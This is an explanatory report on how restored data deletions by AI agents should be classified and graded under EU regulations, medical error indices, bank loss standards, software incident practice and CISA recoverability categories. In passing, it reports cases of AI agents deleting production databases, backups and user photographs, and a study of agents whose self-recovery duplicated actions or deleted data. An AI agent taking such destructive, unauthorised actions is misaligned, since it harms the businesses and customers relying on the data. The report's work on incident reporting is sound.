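The EU's NIS2 directive covers organisations in important sectors, such as energy, health and cloud computing. It defines an incident as an event "compromising the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality" of data or of the services that computer systems provide. The definition does not require harm to anyone or a minimum duration. NIS2 defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised those things but was prevented or did not materialise. A blocked deletion is therefore a near miss, while a deletion that takes effect is an incident, even if it is undone after ten minutes and nobody needed the data.

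Under NIS2, organisations have to report only significant incidents, which include any that have caused severe operational disruption or are capable of causing it. A deletion can therefore qualify because of the disruption it might have caused, even if a backup kept the actual disruption short. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't take into account how severe the harm would have been without recovery.

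The Commission's draft treats a severe service disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act too if an AI system caused it and it is irreversible. If an AI system took down a hospital's appointment system for two days, the outage could be notifiable under NIS2 but not under the AI Act's infrastructure clause, solely because the hospital then recovered every record.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. In its guidelines on breach notification, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, includes temporary loss of availability unless it results from planned maintenance. The booking firm's deletion counts as a breach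 because it accidentally made 20,000 people's data unavailable.

Whoever is responsible for the data must notify the authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. They must still keep an internal record of every breach. Being able to restore the data can remove the duty to notify. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone steals a USB drive that holds encrypted personal data. The theft may not need reporting if the encryption is sound, the encryption key is safe, and the owner has backups and can restore the data in good time.

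"In good time" depends on what people need the data for. The EDPB contrasts a hospital that may have to cancel operations if it loses access to critical medical data even briefly with a media company that can't send its newsletter for several hours. The booking firm falls between them. Its customers were in no physical danger, but some presumably arrived to find no car. The records had been back for a day when the 72 hours ran out, so little further harm was likely, but a cautious firm would still notify because of the harm already done over the weekend.

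The rental offices probably decide what the customers' data is for, in which case the duty to notify the authority falls on them. The booking firm, which handles the data for them, has to tell them of any breach without undue delay, even if the risk is low. It would therefore have to tell them about the deletion, although its host had fixed everything.

Financial firms are covered by a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sets numerical thresholds for "major incidents". Gomez and colleagues list these as more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, and a financial impact above €100,000. Another criterion, data losses, includes critical data that is only temporarily inaccessible. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and meets at least two of the thresholds, though a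 separate rule applies to malicious intrusions.

If the booking firm were a payment company, its 48-hour outage would affect all its clients and last twice as long as the 24-hour threshold. It would have to report a major incident even though it lost only €30,000 and recovered every record. Restoring the data sooner could have kept the outage under the threshold, but restoring it more completely would not have helped. DORA also requires firms to add together related incidents with the same root cause, so a payment company couldn't treat each outage from a badly configured agent as a separate minor incident.

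Any of these texts could still change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that proposed changes to the GDPR and NIS2 were still being negotiated in the summer of 2026.

### Restoration in four layers

Of these schemes, Gomez and colleagues' own framework covers recovery most fully. It has eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and three possible outcomes. "Escalate" calls for international coordination, "alert" for sharing information or offering support, and "discard" for no international response.

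The criterion for irreversible harm has four layers, which an assessor checks in order: containment, restoration of control, restoration of the technical state and restoration of society's state. At the booking firm, staff contain the damage by revoking the agent's token, and they regain control once nothing else can use that token to delete data. The host restores the technical state on Sunday. Society's state is restored only when the rental offices have dealt with their stranded customers, which nobody can confirm by inspecting the database. In the documented cases, most claims of full restoration cover only the technical layer.

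In this framework, though, irreversibility matters only when permanent damage in one country affects others. The booking firm's outage is also too mild for the severity criterion, which starts at the fourth of five levels. The final criterion, for near misses, fits better. It applies when a closely averted incident reveals a failure mode that also affects other systems or countries. If the host's other customers hold tokens that can delete both data and backups, the deletion should produce an alert. If only the booking firm had this fault, the result would be "discard", but that wouldn't mean no harm occurred.

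Gomez and colleagues tried the framework on ten incidents. It escalated five, produced alerts for two and discarded three. None of the ten involved deleted data that was later restored. The closest case was at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at level 2 or 3 and the potential harm at 4 or 5, so the framework produced an alert under its near-miss criterion.

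Something had clearly happened at both Moltbook and the booking firm. The framework could still use the near-miss criterion because a limited harm had shown that a much worse one was possible. It needed two severity ratings for such events, but no separate class. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the ten results depend on the assessors' judgement, and others might have rated the same events differently.

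### Deciding what happened and whom to tell

Whether an event was an incident and whether anyone must report it are separate decisions. Under the GDPR, the booking firm's deletion is a breach even if nobody has to notify the authority. Under NIS2, a short outage is an incident, but organisations need to notify only significant ones. Dixon and Frase would make near misses reportable although nobody suffered harm. A firm with no duty to report may therefore still have had an incident, and a reported event may have caused no lasting harm.

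The decisions differ because a classification is supposed to describe an event accurately, whereas a reporting threshold also has to keep the number of reports manageable. In its draft, the Commission defends the focus on serious incidents partly by arguing that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that require no action. Wei and Heim add that systems for learning from mistakes and systems for holding firms to account tend to need opposite designs, since the prospect of a fine discourages people from volunteering information. A deletion that was undone suits a learning system because the firm can describe what nearly went wrong with little harm to anyone. But Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that required firms to report near misses as of April 2026.

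The reporting deadlines also differ. NIS2 requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. An organisation in the booking firm's position would have to send it on Saturday, while it still believed that its data was gone. The GDPR allows 72 hours, so that report would be due on Monday, by which time the organisation could take the recovery into account. The two reports might describe the loss quite differently, even if the organisation was honest in both. Anyone counting permanent losses from such reports needs the later one, or an update to the earlier one.

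The table gives the most likely result for the booking firm's deletion under each rule, assuming where necessary that the firm was in the sector the rule covers.

| Rule | Whom it covers | How it classifies the deletion | Whether anyone must report it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone may submit a report | Incident | No |
| Dixon and Frase | Whoever a mandatory scheme names | Incident | Yes, if a government adopts the proposal |
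| Wei and Heim | Depends on the reporting system | Harm event | Depends on the reporting system |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Probably not a serious incident | No |
| AI Act and code of practice, general-purpose models | Providers of models with systemic risk | Probably not a serious incident | No |
| SB 53 | Frontier model developers | Not a critical safety incident | No |
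| NIS2 | Organisations in important sectors | Incident, and significant if it caused or could have caused severe disruption | Yes, if significant |
| GDPR | Organisations that handle personal data | Personal data breach | Internal record always; notice to the authority if there is a risk to people |
| DORA | Financial firms | Major incident, if it hit a critical service | Yes |
| Gomez and colleagues | Bodies that coordinate international responses | Alert, if other systems share the fault | The framework proposes sharing information |

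## How medicine, banking and software operations classify errors put right

Hospitals classify errors by whether they reached the patient. Banks classify them by how much money was lost, although they also use "near miss" for some mistakes that they reversed in time. Software teams consider whether a service suffered or somebody had to step in. If an AI agent deletes data that is later restored, the classification can depend on which of these tests is used.

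### Whether the error reached the patient

Suppose a pharmacist prepares ten times the intended dose of a blood thinner. The same mistake can have different outcomes. A nurse may notice it and throw the dose away. She may give the dose to the patient, who shows no ill effects. Or the patient may bleed, receive an antidote and go home well.

In World Health Organization (WHO) definitions reproduced by Hamad Medical Corporation, a hospital group in Qatar, a near miss is an incident that did not reach the patient. A no-harm incident reached the patient but caused no discernible harm. An incident that harmed the patient is a harmful incident, even if the patient later recovers.

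The WHO defines a near miss more narrowly than the OECD does. If a patient swallows an overdose and feels no effects, the event is a near miss under the OECD's definition because it could have caused harm but did not. The WHO classifies it as a no-harm incident because the safeguards had failed and only luck or the patient's resilience prevented harm. An AI agent's deletion can therefore be harmless without being a near miss in the hospital sense.

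An error can reach a patient without harming them. In an example from *Patient Safety Definitions*, a glossary from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a nurse gives a patient the wrong medicine, and the patient recognises the error and refuses to take it. IHI counts this as an incident. Similarly, a rental clerk might notice that a booking has vanished and find it in a confirmation email before the customer has to wait. Here too the error reached a person, the clerk, who prevented the harm.

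The WHO also defines a "mitigating factor" as an action or circumstance that prevents or moderates an incident's progress towards harming a patient. A backup can do either. Software prevented harm when it restored the shop's database at 4 a.m., but Railway's copy only moderated the harm at PocketOS because customers had already arrived for their cars.

### Nine categories of medication error

An American body, the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), uses a finer scale, an index of nine categories lettered A to I. It saw the need for a standard in 1996 and revised the index in October 2022.

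NCC MERP also publishes a flowchart for choosing between them. The assessor first asks whether an error occurred, whether it reached the patient and whether it contributed to a death. If the patient survived unharmed, the assessor asks whether the patient needed intervention or extra monitoring. If the patient was harmed, the assessor asks whether staff had to intervene to keep the patient alive, whether the harm was permanent, and whether it led to or prolonged a hospital stay.

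The agent events below are only rough counterparts.

| Category | Medication error | Closest event involving an agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could cause an error | A token allows an agent to delete live data |
| B | The error does not reach the patient | A permission check blocks the deletion, or software restores the data before anyone needs it |
| C | The error reaches the patient without harm | A customer sees an error message, reloads the page and pays |
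| D | The patient needs monitoring or an intervention to rule out or prevent harm | Staff check 40 interrupted payments for double charges and find none |
| E | Temporary harm that needs an intervention | A shop closes for four hours while its staff load a backup |
| F | Temporary harm that causes or prolongs a hospital stay | A firm is offline for days and needs its host's specialists |
| G | Permanent harm | A user loses photographs for good |
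| H | The patient needs an intervention to stay alive | A firm would have closed without its host's hidden copy |
| I | The error may have contributed to a death | A firm closes for good |

NCC MERP (2022) groups B, C and D as errors without harm, and E to H as errors with harm. An error that makes a patient bleed belongs in E or F if the patient recovers completely. Recovery keeps the error out of G, which is for permanent harm, but doesn't move it to D, which is for errors where the patient needed monitoring or treatment but was never harmed.

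This distinction works well for restored data. If staff restore a database after customers notice the fault but before it harms them, the deletion falls under category D. If customers have already lost an afternoon, it falls under category E, even if the restoration is perfect. DataTalks.Club and PocketOS would both probably fall under category F, if help from the host's specialists is equivalent to a hospital stay.

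Category H is unusual because it depends on whether the patient needed life-saving treatment. A patient whose heart stops but who leaves hospital in perfect health still belongs there, because the flowchart's question about life-saving treatment comes before its question about permanent harm. The category therefore records how close the patient came to dying. Its place after G means little, because since 2001 NCC MERP has drawn the index as a circle that gives every category an equal area.

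### Where the medical analogy weakens

NCC MERP (2001) defines harm as impairment of the body's structure or of physical, emotional or psychological function, or pain that results from it. Lost sales and wasted time don't qualify. Taken literally, the index would put most agents' deletions no higher than category D. Anyone who applies it to data has to define harm differently, and whether damage that was undone counts as an incident or a near miss then depends largely on that definition.

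The analogy also requires deciding who the patient is. If it is the database, every deletion that takes effect reaches the patient, including the one at 4 a.m., which reaches nobody if the patient is the people who use the database. The second reading is closer to the WHO's definition of a patient as a person who receives health care. On that reading, the data is more like the medicine, and an outage is like a missed dose. NCC MERP notes that an error of omission does reach the patient, so an agent's error can reach customers by keeping them from getting what they came for.

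A medication error normally affects one patient, but a deletion may affect thousands of customers in different ways. When the booking firm lost access to 20,000 people's records, most of them probably had no plans to collect a car that weekend and never noticed, while others might have missed a holiday. A single letter from the index can't describe both groups. A register could record the worst category and the number of people in it, but that would be an addition to the index.

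Even in hospitals, people can disagree about which lettered category an error belongs in. For *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), researchers asked all 550 contacts of a medication-error reporting system to classify 27 scenarios. They noted that people could read some of the nine categories as substantially similar. Engineers grading outages would also have to translate each category into software terms first.

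### Citigroup's 81 trillion dollars

Banks sometimes call a mistake a near miss even though it took effect. In April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. According to CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account*, a payments employee and a second worker missed the error, and the transaction went through the next day. A third employee spotted it an hour and a half later, and the bank reversed it several hours after that. Citigroup disclosed the near miss to the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

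The Financial Times' original report, *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'* (2025), attributes the mistake to an input error and a back-up system with a cumbersome user interface. "Back-up" here apparently means a substitute way of entering payments, not copies of data like those that saved PocketOS.

Press reports explain the "near miss" label in two ways. Fortune (2025) writes that the event was a near miss because no funds left Citigroup. ARY News' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* describes a near miss as a case in which a bank processes the wrong amount but can recover the funds. These explanations differ on payments that leave and are later returned. If an agent pays a supplier twice on Monday and the supplier returns the extra payment on Thursday, the error can be a near miss under ARY News' explanation but not under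 Fortune's, because the money left.

Citigroup's statement to Fortune fits the first explanation. The bank said that the error involved two of its own ledger accounts, that it could not have executed a payment of that size, and that other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. No outsider had to return anything. The case is therefore more like the shop's 4 a.m. deletion than like PocketOS, and it is weak support for calling a two-day outage a near miss.

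It also shows that a headline figure can be a very poor guide to what might have happened. Fortune points out that $81 trillion is more than one and a half times the combined value of all the companies in the S&P 500. Citigroup itself was worth about $150 billion. If its other controls worked as it claimed, the money at risk was far less than $81 trillion, and possibly nothing.

In early 2025 the Financial Times presented Citigroup's near misses as a sign that the bank was still struggling to fix its operations, nearly five years after it mistakenly sent $900 million to creditors of the cosmetics group Revlon. That money did leave the bank, and the error led to the chief executive's removal, large fines and regulators' orders to fix the underlying weaknesses.

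Regulators can learn a good deal about such weaknesses from near misses. ThinkAdvisor's *Citi Erroneously Credited $81 Trillion to Client Account* (2025), citing the Financial Times, reports that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion each in 2024. A bank that deleted such events from its records whenever it reversed them would look safer than it was.

### Gross loss, net loss and the five-day rule

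Bank regulators use a different test to decide how much capital a bank must hold to absorb losses. The Basel Committee's *OPE25 Standardised approach*, part of the international standards for banks, covers losses from events such as fraud, failed systems and processing errors. For larger banks, the formula includes 15 times the average annual loss over ten years. An extra loss of €1 million in one year therefore adds €1.5 million to that part of the formula, although national regulators can remove the effect of losses on required capital.

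Gross loss is the loss before recoveries, and net loss is the loss after them. The Basel Committee treats a recovery as a separate, later event in which a third party provides money or another economic benefit. Its examples include the return of misdirected transfers. A bank can subtract a recovery only after the money arrives, so a supplier's promise to repay doesn't count.

Suppose a bank's agent pays a supplier €500,000 twice, and the bank spends €8,000 on lawyers to recover the second payment. Its gross loss is €508,000. Once the supplier repays, its net loss is €8,000, which is below the standard's minimum of €20,000, so the event stays out of the loss data used in the formula. If the lawyers had charged €25,000, the bank would include the event as a €25,000 loss.

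The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 575/2013*, adopted in May 2026, requires banks to leave out losses that they fully recover within five working days. If they recover only part of the money by then, they record the rest as gross loss. A surplus payment of €500,000 returned within that time would not appear in the gross figure. If it came back after six working days, the full amount would appear, although the net loss would be the same.

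The deadline at least stops an event's classification from changing indefinitely. Under a five-day rule, whoever recorded the PocketOS deletion would wait until the following Friday and then classify what remained. But if the classification depended only on whether a business got its data back, the business could suffer badly for four working days and the gross figure would not include any of that harm.

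### What a repaired asset costs a bank

The distinction between gross and net loss is harder to apply to a deleted database. When a bank restores data from its own backup, it receives nothing from a third party, so the restoration isn't a recovery in the Basel Committee's sense. The committee's guidance on damaged assets fits better. Under that guidance, the bank's loss is the cost of the repair and any remaining clean-up, plus any fall in the asset's value in the bank's accounts if the repair is only partial.

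Even a complete repair therefore leaves a loss equal to what the repair cost. The guidance doesn't specifically mention data, and many databases have no book value, but the committee also requires banks to count the cost of restoring their position before an event.

Banks exclude spending on upgrades and improvements, but it can be hard to separate this from recovery costs, as with Grigorev's higher AWS bill. The first month's extra charge paid for the support that found his snapshot, so it looks like a recovery cost. The extra charges after the database was restored look more like spending on an improvement.

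The committee's list doesn't mention income a bank failed to earn or time its customers wasted, so a small recorded loss is poor evidence that an outage did little harm. A bank that went offline for two days and then restored everything might have to report a major incident under DORA while recording only a small operational loss.

One part of the standard does recognise temporary harm. If a bank overcharges a customer and refunds the money in a later accounting period, it has a "timing loss", even though the net effect over time is zero. There is no operational loss if the refund falls in the same period. The committee explains that a timing loss may have made the bank's financial statements materially wrong in the meantime. Investors who relied on those statements are in much the same position as a traveller who relied on a booking that was missing for a day.

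The committee's loss standard has no category for near misses, because an event that costs nothing can't reach the minimum loss. Banks can keep broader records to manage risk. The textbook chapter *Internal Operational Risk Event Loss Data* prefers the name "operational risk event data" because the records cover more than losses. So a bank may report an event to its regulator as a near miss, as Citigroup did, and add nothing to its loss data.

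### When a rollback triggers a review

Software operators care less about the final balance than about whether the service worked. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, another chapter of its handbook on running large services, explains when its teams write a postmortem, a review of what happened, why, and how to prevent a repeat. Teams have some freedom, but the common triggers are:

- downtime or poor service that users can see, beyond a set threshold;
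- data loss of any kind;
- intervention by an on-call engineer, such as rolling back a release or rerouting traffic;
- a recovery that takes longer than a set time;
- a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person had to discover the problem.

Under the third trigger, an engineer's rollback is itself a reason for a review. This is the opposite of the near-miss argument, in which a successful rollback makes the event less than an incident. Nobody has to decide whether anyone was harmed, and the rollback is normally easy to find in the logs.

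"Data loss of any kind" is less clear, because Google doesn't specify whether it includes data that is later restored. This seldom matters. The PocketOS deletion, for example, would qualify anyway because of its visible disruption and slow recovery. But no customer saw the shop's 4 a.m. deletion and no engineer intervened, so a review might depend entirely on whether ten minutes without the data counts as losing it. Google also lets anyone with a stake in the event request a review, so the shop owner could ask for one.

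Google describes an engineer whose release took down a critical service for four minutes. He rolled it back immediately, which prevented a much longer outage. The company still calls this an incident, but his colleagues gave him two bonuses and an audience of thousands applauded him. This suggests that counting repaired failures as incidents need not discourage people from reporting them. But it is one anecdote from a company praising its own culture, and a small firm facing angry customers may be less generous to the engineer.

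A second chapter, *Postmortem Culture*, describes an accident at Google that more closely resembles an agent's deletion. A bug in automated maintenance software took thousands of servers offline at once. The software was supposed to erase the drives of machines Google was retiring, and the erased contents could not be retrieved. The machines were proxies and caches, which usually hold copies of data stored elsewhere, so the main damage was presumably to the service. A test based only on permanent data loss could have excluded this accident.

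### What ITIL means by an incident

AXELOS's *ITIL 4 Foundation Glossary* (2020), part of a widely used set of guides to running IT services, defines an incident as an unplanned interruption to a service or a reduction in its quality. The definition doesn't require permanent loss or set a minimum duration. A "major incident" has a significant effect on the business and needs an immediate, coordinated response, which fairly describes that weekend at PocketOS.

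The same glossary defines incident management as limiting an incident's effects by restoring normal service as quickly as possible. Restoring service therefore ends an incident but doesn't change its classification. If it did, a team that always restored its services would have no incidents to manage, however often those services failed.

An older edition, the UK Government's *ITIL V3 Glossary* (2011), also counted component failures that had not yet affected service as incidents. Its example was the failure of one disk in a mirror set, a group of disks that hold identical data so that users notice nothing when one fails. If an agent erased one of these disks, it would be an incident at once under the 2011 definition, but under the 2020 definition only if the service became slower or otherwise worse.

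This change matters when agents destroy backups. Suppose Grigorev's agent had deleted only his snapshots and left the live database running. His students would have noticed nothing, but a later fault could have made their data unrecoverable. The older definition arguably covers the loss of such a safeguard, whereas the newer one applies only once users are affected. The newer definition seems to have lasted. ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Management Practices Explained* dates the announcement of the latest edition to January 2026, and MindMesh Academy's *Glossary*, a study guide for that edition, gives the same short definition of an incident.

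Security teams often use "incident" more broadly. CWDS's *Incident Security and ITIL*, a California government glossary, gives the ITIL definition alongside a security definition that includes events that only potentially endanger data. Two colleagues using different definitions could therefore disagree about whether the same deletion was an incident.

### Three tests and their purposes

The table applies each field's test to the same events. The medical column assumes that the people who rely on a service are the patients and that lost time or money can count as harm.

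| Event | Medicine: reach and harm | Banking: net loss | Software: interruption or intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software restores a shop's database at 4 a.m. before anyone visits | Near miss (B) | Nothing to record | An interruption, read literally; the need for a review is unclear |
| The same happens at noon, and 40 customers return that evening | Reached the customers (C or D) | Probably nothing | Incident |
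| PocketOS loses its data for two days | Temporary harm (probably F) | The cost of the recovery, if large enough | Incident, probably major, with a written review |
| An agent pays a supplier twice, and the surplus comes back on Thursday | Depends on whether the payer ran short of money | No loss apart from charges | Perhaps no incident, since the payment service worked |
| A user loses photographs for good | Permanent harm (G) | Little, if the files had no book value | Data loss, with a written review |

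The software operations test handles the duplicate payment poorly, because nothing broke down and the agent may have used the payment service as its designers intended, apart from sending the payment twice. The net-loss test handles the payment better but ignores most of what happened during the noon outage. Asking whether an error reached someone works for both cases, although it depends on the wider meaning of harm.

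These classifications differ because the records serve different purposes. NCC MERP wants hospitals to track errors consistently and learn from them, so its index includes errors that harmed nobody and separates those that a safeguard caught from those that were harmless by luck. Capital rules are used to estimate how much money a bank might lose. Recovered money can absorb the next loss, so it makes sense to subtract it. Engineers have to keep a service running, so they record the interruption and the effort needed to end it.

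Applying a test outside its purpose causes problems. An insurer that asked only whether an error reached anyone would learn little about what it had to pay. A register meant to help developers learn would lose useful cases if it adopted the banks' €20,000 minimum. The Replit deletion would hardly have been worth recording if judged by net loss, but it exposed a connection between development and production databases that Replit then changed for its other customers.

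## Counting downtime, labour and missing data

Anyone who records a repaired deletion as an incident still has to grade it. A bank's net loss is too narrow for this, because it leaves out lost sales and customers' wasted time. The residual loss includes both, and an assessor can estimate it as a sum:

residual loss = (hours of outage × value of an hour) + recovery labour + cost of rebuilding data + value of data never rebuilt + losses to customers and other third parties

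An hour of downtime costs a shop the profit on sales it never recovers. Counting the full revenue for that hour would overstate the loss, because the shop still has the unsold goods and some customers return that evening. A shop also loses more in an hour at noon than in one at 4 a.m., so an assessor with hourly sales records should use the figures for the hours when the shop was down.

Recovery labour includes finding a backup, loading it and checking the result, as well as any outside help. A firm pays its salaried staff anyway, so its loss is the work they would otherwise have done. Their wages are a rough estimate of that work's value.

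The next two terms cover data written after the recovery point, which is when the last usable copy was made. Staff can reconstruct some of this data from receipts and emails, which takes work. The rest stays missing, and the assessor has to estimate what it would have earned or what its owner would have paid to get it back.

Losses to third parties are easy to count twice. If customers lose $500 and the shop compensates them in full, the total loss is still $500, because the payment only moves the loss to the shop. Third-party losses are also easy to miss. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes its recovery costs from a survey by the security company Sophos, which asked firms to consider downtime, staff time, devices, networks and lost opportunities but did not mention customers' losses. If PocketOS had been asked a similar question, its answer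 might have left out the weekend that the rental firms spent rebuilding their bookings.

### Two deletions of one database

Suppose an agent deletes an online shop's order database. The shop takes ten orders an hour, day and night, and makes $20 on each. If customers who can't order go elsewhere, an hour of outage costs it $200. These numbers are invented.

In one version of the story, the shop keeps a continuous history of changes, and an engineer restores every order within ten minutes. In the other, the history stopped recording unnoticed some time ago. The staff need thirty hours to get the shop running again from a five-day-old copy, which is missing 1,200 orders. They later rebuild 1,100 of these from card payments and emails. They can't work out what was in the other 100 orders, so they refund those customers and lose the profit.

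| Part of the loss | Restored in ten minutes | Restored in thirty hours |
|---|---|---|
| Outage, at $200 an hour | $33 | $6,000 |
| Recovery labour, at $60 an hour | $60 for one hour | $3,600 for 60 hours |
| Rebuilding orders, at $5 each | $0 | $5,500 for 1,100 orders |
| Orders never rebuilt, at $20 each | $0 | $2,000 for 100 orders |
| Customers' losses | $7 for two people's wasted minutes | $3,000 for 300 late parcels |
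| **Residual loss** | **$100** | **$20,100** |

The outage accounts for less than a third of the larger loss, so a register that recorded only downtime would leave out most of it. A fresh copy would have saved the shop $7,500 on rebuilt and missing orders, even if reopening had still taken thirty hours. The estimates are rough, but the two cases would still differ if the figures were considerably off. If half of the customers turned away during the longer outage came back later, the loss would still be $17,100.

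MIT FutureTech, a research group, publishes a severity scale on which a direct financial loss below $10,000 is "negligible" and one between $10,000 and $1 million is "minor". The shop's share of the loss would be negligible after the ten-minute restoration and minor after the thirty-hour one.

The agent ran the same command with the same token both times, and the grade changed only because the shop's history of changes had stopped recording. Different grades are reasonable if the grade is meant to measure how much harm occurred. But the grade would be a poor way to compare agents, because an agent used mostly by firms with good backups would look safer than an identical one used by firms without them.

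### What doesn't fit into the sum

Lost trust is partly a financial loss. Some of the shop's customers may never come back after the thirty-hour outage, and their lost orders would count toward the total damage if anyone could identify them. But these losses appear over months, long after somebody has filed the incident report, and are hard to separate from the effects of changes in prices and competition.

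Exposed personal data is harder to price. If an agent makes a folder of customer files public for an hour, the firm can add up its own costs for lawyers and notification letters, but that total reflects little of the harm to a customer whose new address reaches a violent former partner.

MIT FutureTech grades a breach of identifiable data as minor if it affects up to 1,000 people, substantial if it affects up to a million and severe above that. This avoids putting a price on privacy, but the grades mostly don't reflect how sensitive the data is, although the lowest one mentions "basic data". A leak of shoe sizes and a leak of diagnoses could get the same grade if they affected the same number of people.

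An assessor also can't simply add a privacy grade to a financial one. Mylius, whose rating tool uses a similar scale, doesn't claim that a level means the same in different categories. When Gomez and colleagues tested their escalation framework, two incidents scored level 3 in several categories at once but never reached level 4, because the framework had no way to combine the scores. For a repaired deletion, it seems best to list the sum of money alongside separate entries for exposed data, effects on health and anything else that can't sensibly be priced. The drawback is that two incidents may then have no clear ranking.

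### Costs that recovery adds

Recovery can cause further losses. Suppose that two days after the shop reopens on its old copy, its hosting company finds a newer copy with all the missing orders. By then customers have placed another 480 orders. If the staff load the newer copy over the live database, they get 1,200 orders back but delete the 480 new ones. To keep both sets, they need to merge the databases, which takes longer and may leave conflicts that someone has to settle by hand.

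The problem gets worse when several agents work on the same system. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents, notes that undoing one agent's actions may require coordination with the others, because their actions can interleave. For example, if one agent has already sent out parcels using another's stock figures, restoring the old figures won't bring the parcels back.

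A backup can also contain faults that somebody has since corrected. If the shop fixed a wrong price on Wednesday and restores Tuesday's database, it will sell at the wrong price again. In *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, NIST's current guide to security incidents, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) advise organisations to check backups for corruption and signs of intrusion before using them, and to verify the restored system before putting it online. They also advise considering whether to restore everything or only the affected files. A two-hour inspection would prolong the outage and cost the shop $400, which is cheap if it prevents a second failure.

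Restoring an agent's own state can revive authority that the agent has already used up, according to the survey *Always-On Agents*. Suppose a manager approves one payment, the agent makes it, and an engineer then restores the agent to its state just before the payment. The approval may look unused, and the agent may pay again. None of the 435 works coded in the survey tested what happens when someone undoes an agent's external actions after its authority for them has lapsed.

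Agents also do harm when they try to recover from their own failures. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) studied agents that write blocks of code to operate AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. When a block fails after some of its changes have taken effect, the agent rewrites it and continues. The researchers sampled 200 possible partial failures of this kind from recorded runs of ten models and confirmed 145. They could determine the outcome of 143, and in 30 of those the recovery did harm that remained when the run ended.

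After weighting the sample, Trofimov and Novikov estimated that 24.6% of partial failures led to a harmful recovery. Two thirds of these duplicated something the agent had already done. The others deleted users' data or made a new mistake, such as ordering the wrong product. A rule that flagged repeated calls caught 75% of the duplications but only 41% of all the harm, so a firm that checked only for duplicate payments and orders could miss more than half of the harm. The apps were simulated and the agents repaired their own work, whereas an engineer loading a backup may do much better.

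Reversing a payment can hurt people who relied on it. Suppose an agent pays a supplier $50,000 twice, and the supplier assumes the second payment covers an overdue invoice and spends it on wages. When the payer's bank recovers the money, the supplier's account is overdrawn. The payer has lost almost nothing, but the supplier's loss belongs in the third-party term. Vanlightly mentions similar chains of effects, in which corrupted data triggers other systems or a financial system makes the wrong trades.

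An assessor must decide whether to attribute all this to the original deletion. If the recovery was a sensible response, its costs are part of what the deletion caused, as the rental firms' emergency work was. If an engineer carelessly restores the wrong database, it may be clearer to record a second incident and link it to the first. Otherwise the agent's record would include an error that had little to do with the agent.

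### How security agencies grade recovery

Cybersecurity agencies have graded recovery for years. NIST's 2012 guide to handling security incidents, SP 800-61 Revision 2, treated recoverability as a kind of impact separate from effects on services and information. The *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), follow that division and list four categories of recoverability. The cases in the last column are only approximate matches.

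| Category | CISA's definition | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | Recovery time is predictable with existing resources | The shop's ten-minute restoration |
| Supplemented | Recovery time is predictable with additional resources | A firm hires a contractor for a planned two-day rebuild |
| Extended | Recovery time is unpredictable, and outside help is needed | DataTalks.Club and PocketOS |
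| Not recoverable | Recovery is impossible, as when someone has published stolen data | The photographs lost on Google Antigravity |

These categories grade how difficult a recovery is, which can differ greatly from how much harm the outage does. If a company restores a billion files at a known rate over four days, its recovery is "regular", even though its customers may have no service all that time. CISA covers that loss of service under functional impact, which ranges from no effect to the denial of a critical service. The shop's missing orders are harder to classify, because the information categories mostly concern stolen data and destroyed systems.

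The rating is also a forecast, because federal agencies must notify CISA within an hour of their security team identifying an incident, and they estimate the time and resources needed for recovery at that point. An hour after the PocketOS deletion, Crane might reasonably have chosen "not recoverable". CISA asks agencies to send updated information as it becomes available, and a register would also need updates to grade the harm that actually occurred.

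In April 2025, NIST replaced Revision 2 with Revision 3, a complete rewrite by Nelson and colleagues about managing cybersecurity risk. It leaves out most of the detailed instructions because NIST judged that these now change too often for a fixed document. Revision 3 lists recoverability only as one example of a factor for deciding which incidents to handle first, and it has no table of categories. Nelson and colleagues also write that recovery used to take a day or two and now often takes weeks or months, which makes its cost more important to record.

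CISA's incident scoring system also uses recoverability. *Cyber Incident Classification in the OSCE Region* explains that the system scores an incident in eight categories and combines the scores into a weighted average between 0 and 100. If all eight categories had equal weight, changing recoverability from the best score to the worst would add 12.5 points. CISA's actual weights may give recoverability more or less influence.

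One of the other categories, potential impact, estimates the national effect of losing the affected organisation's services completely. The final score therefore combines what happened with what might have happened, so an incident that caused harm can get the same score as one that only could have. The score then determines a priority level, from "negligible" to "emergency", defined by effects on areas such as public health and national security. Almost every deletion in the documented cases would fall near the bottom of this scale.

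### Irremediable harm to people

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights measure recovery by what happens to people. According to the official commentary, reproduced in Shift's *Pillar 2*, the severity of a company's effect on human rights depends on the effect's "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale means how grave the effect is, and scope means how many people it reaches.

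The United Nations' guide to the principles, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), applies much the same test as Dixon and Frase's "remediability". It treats harm as irremediable to the extent that nobody can restore those affected to their earlier situation. Money counts as a remedy only to the extent that it can restore them.

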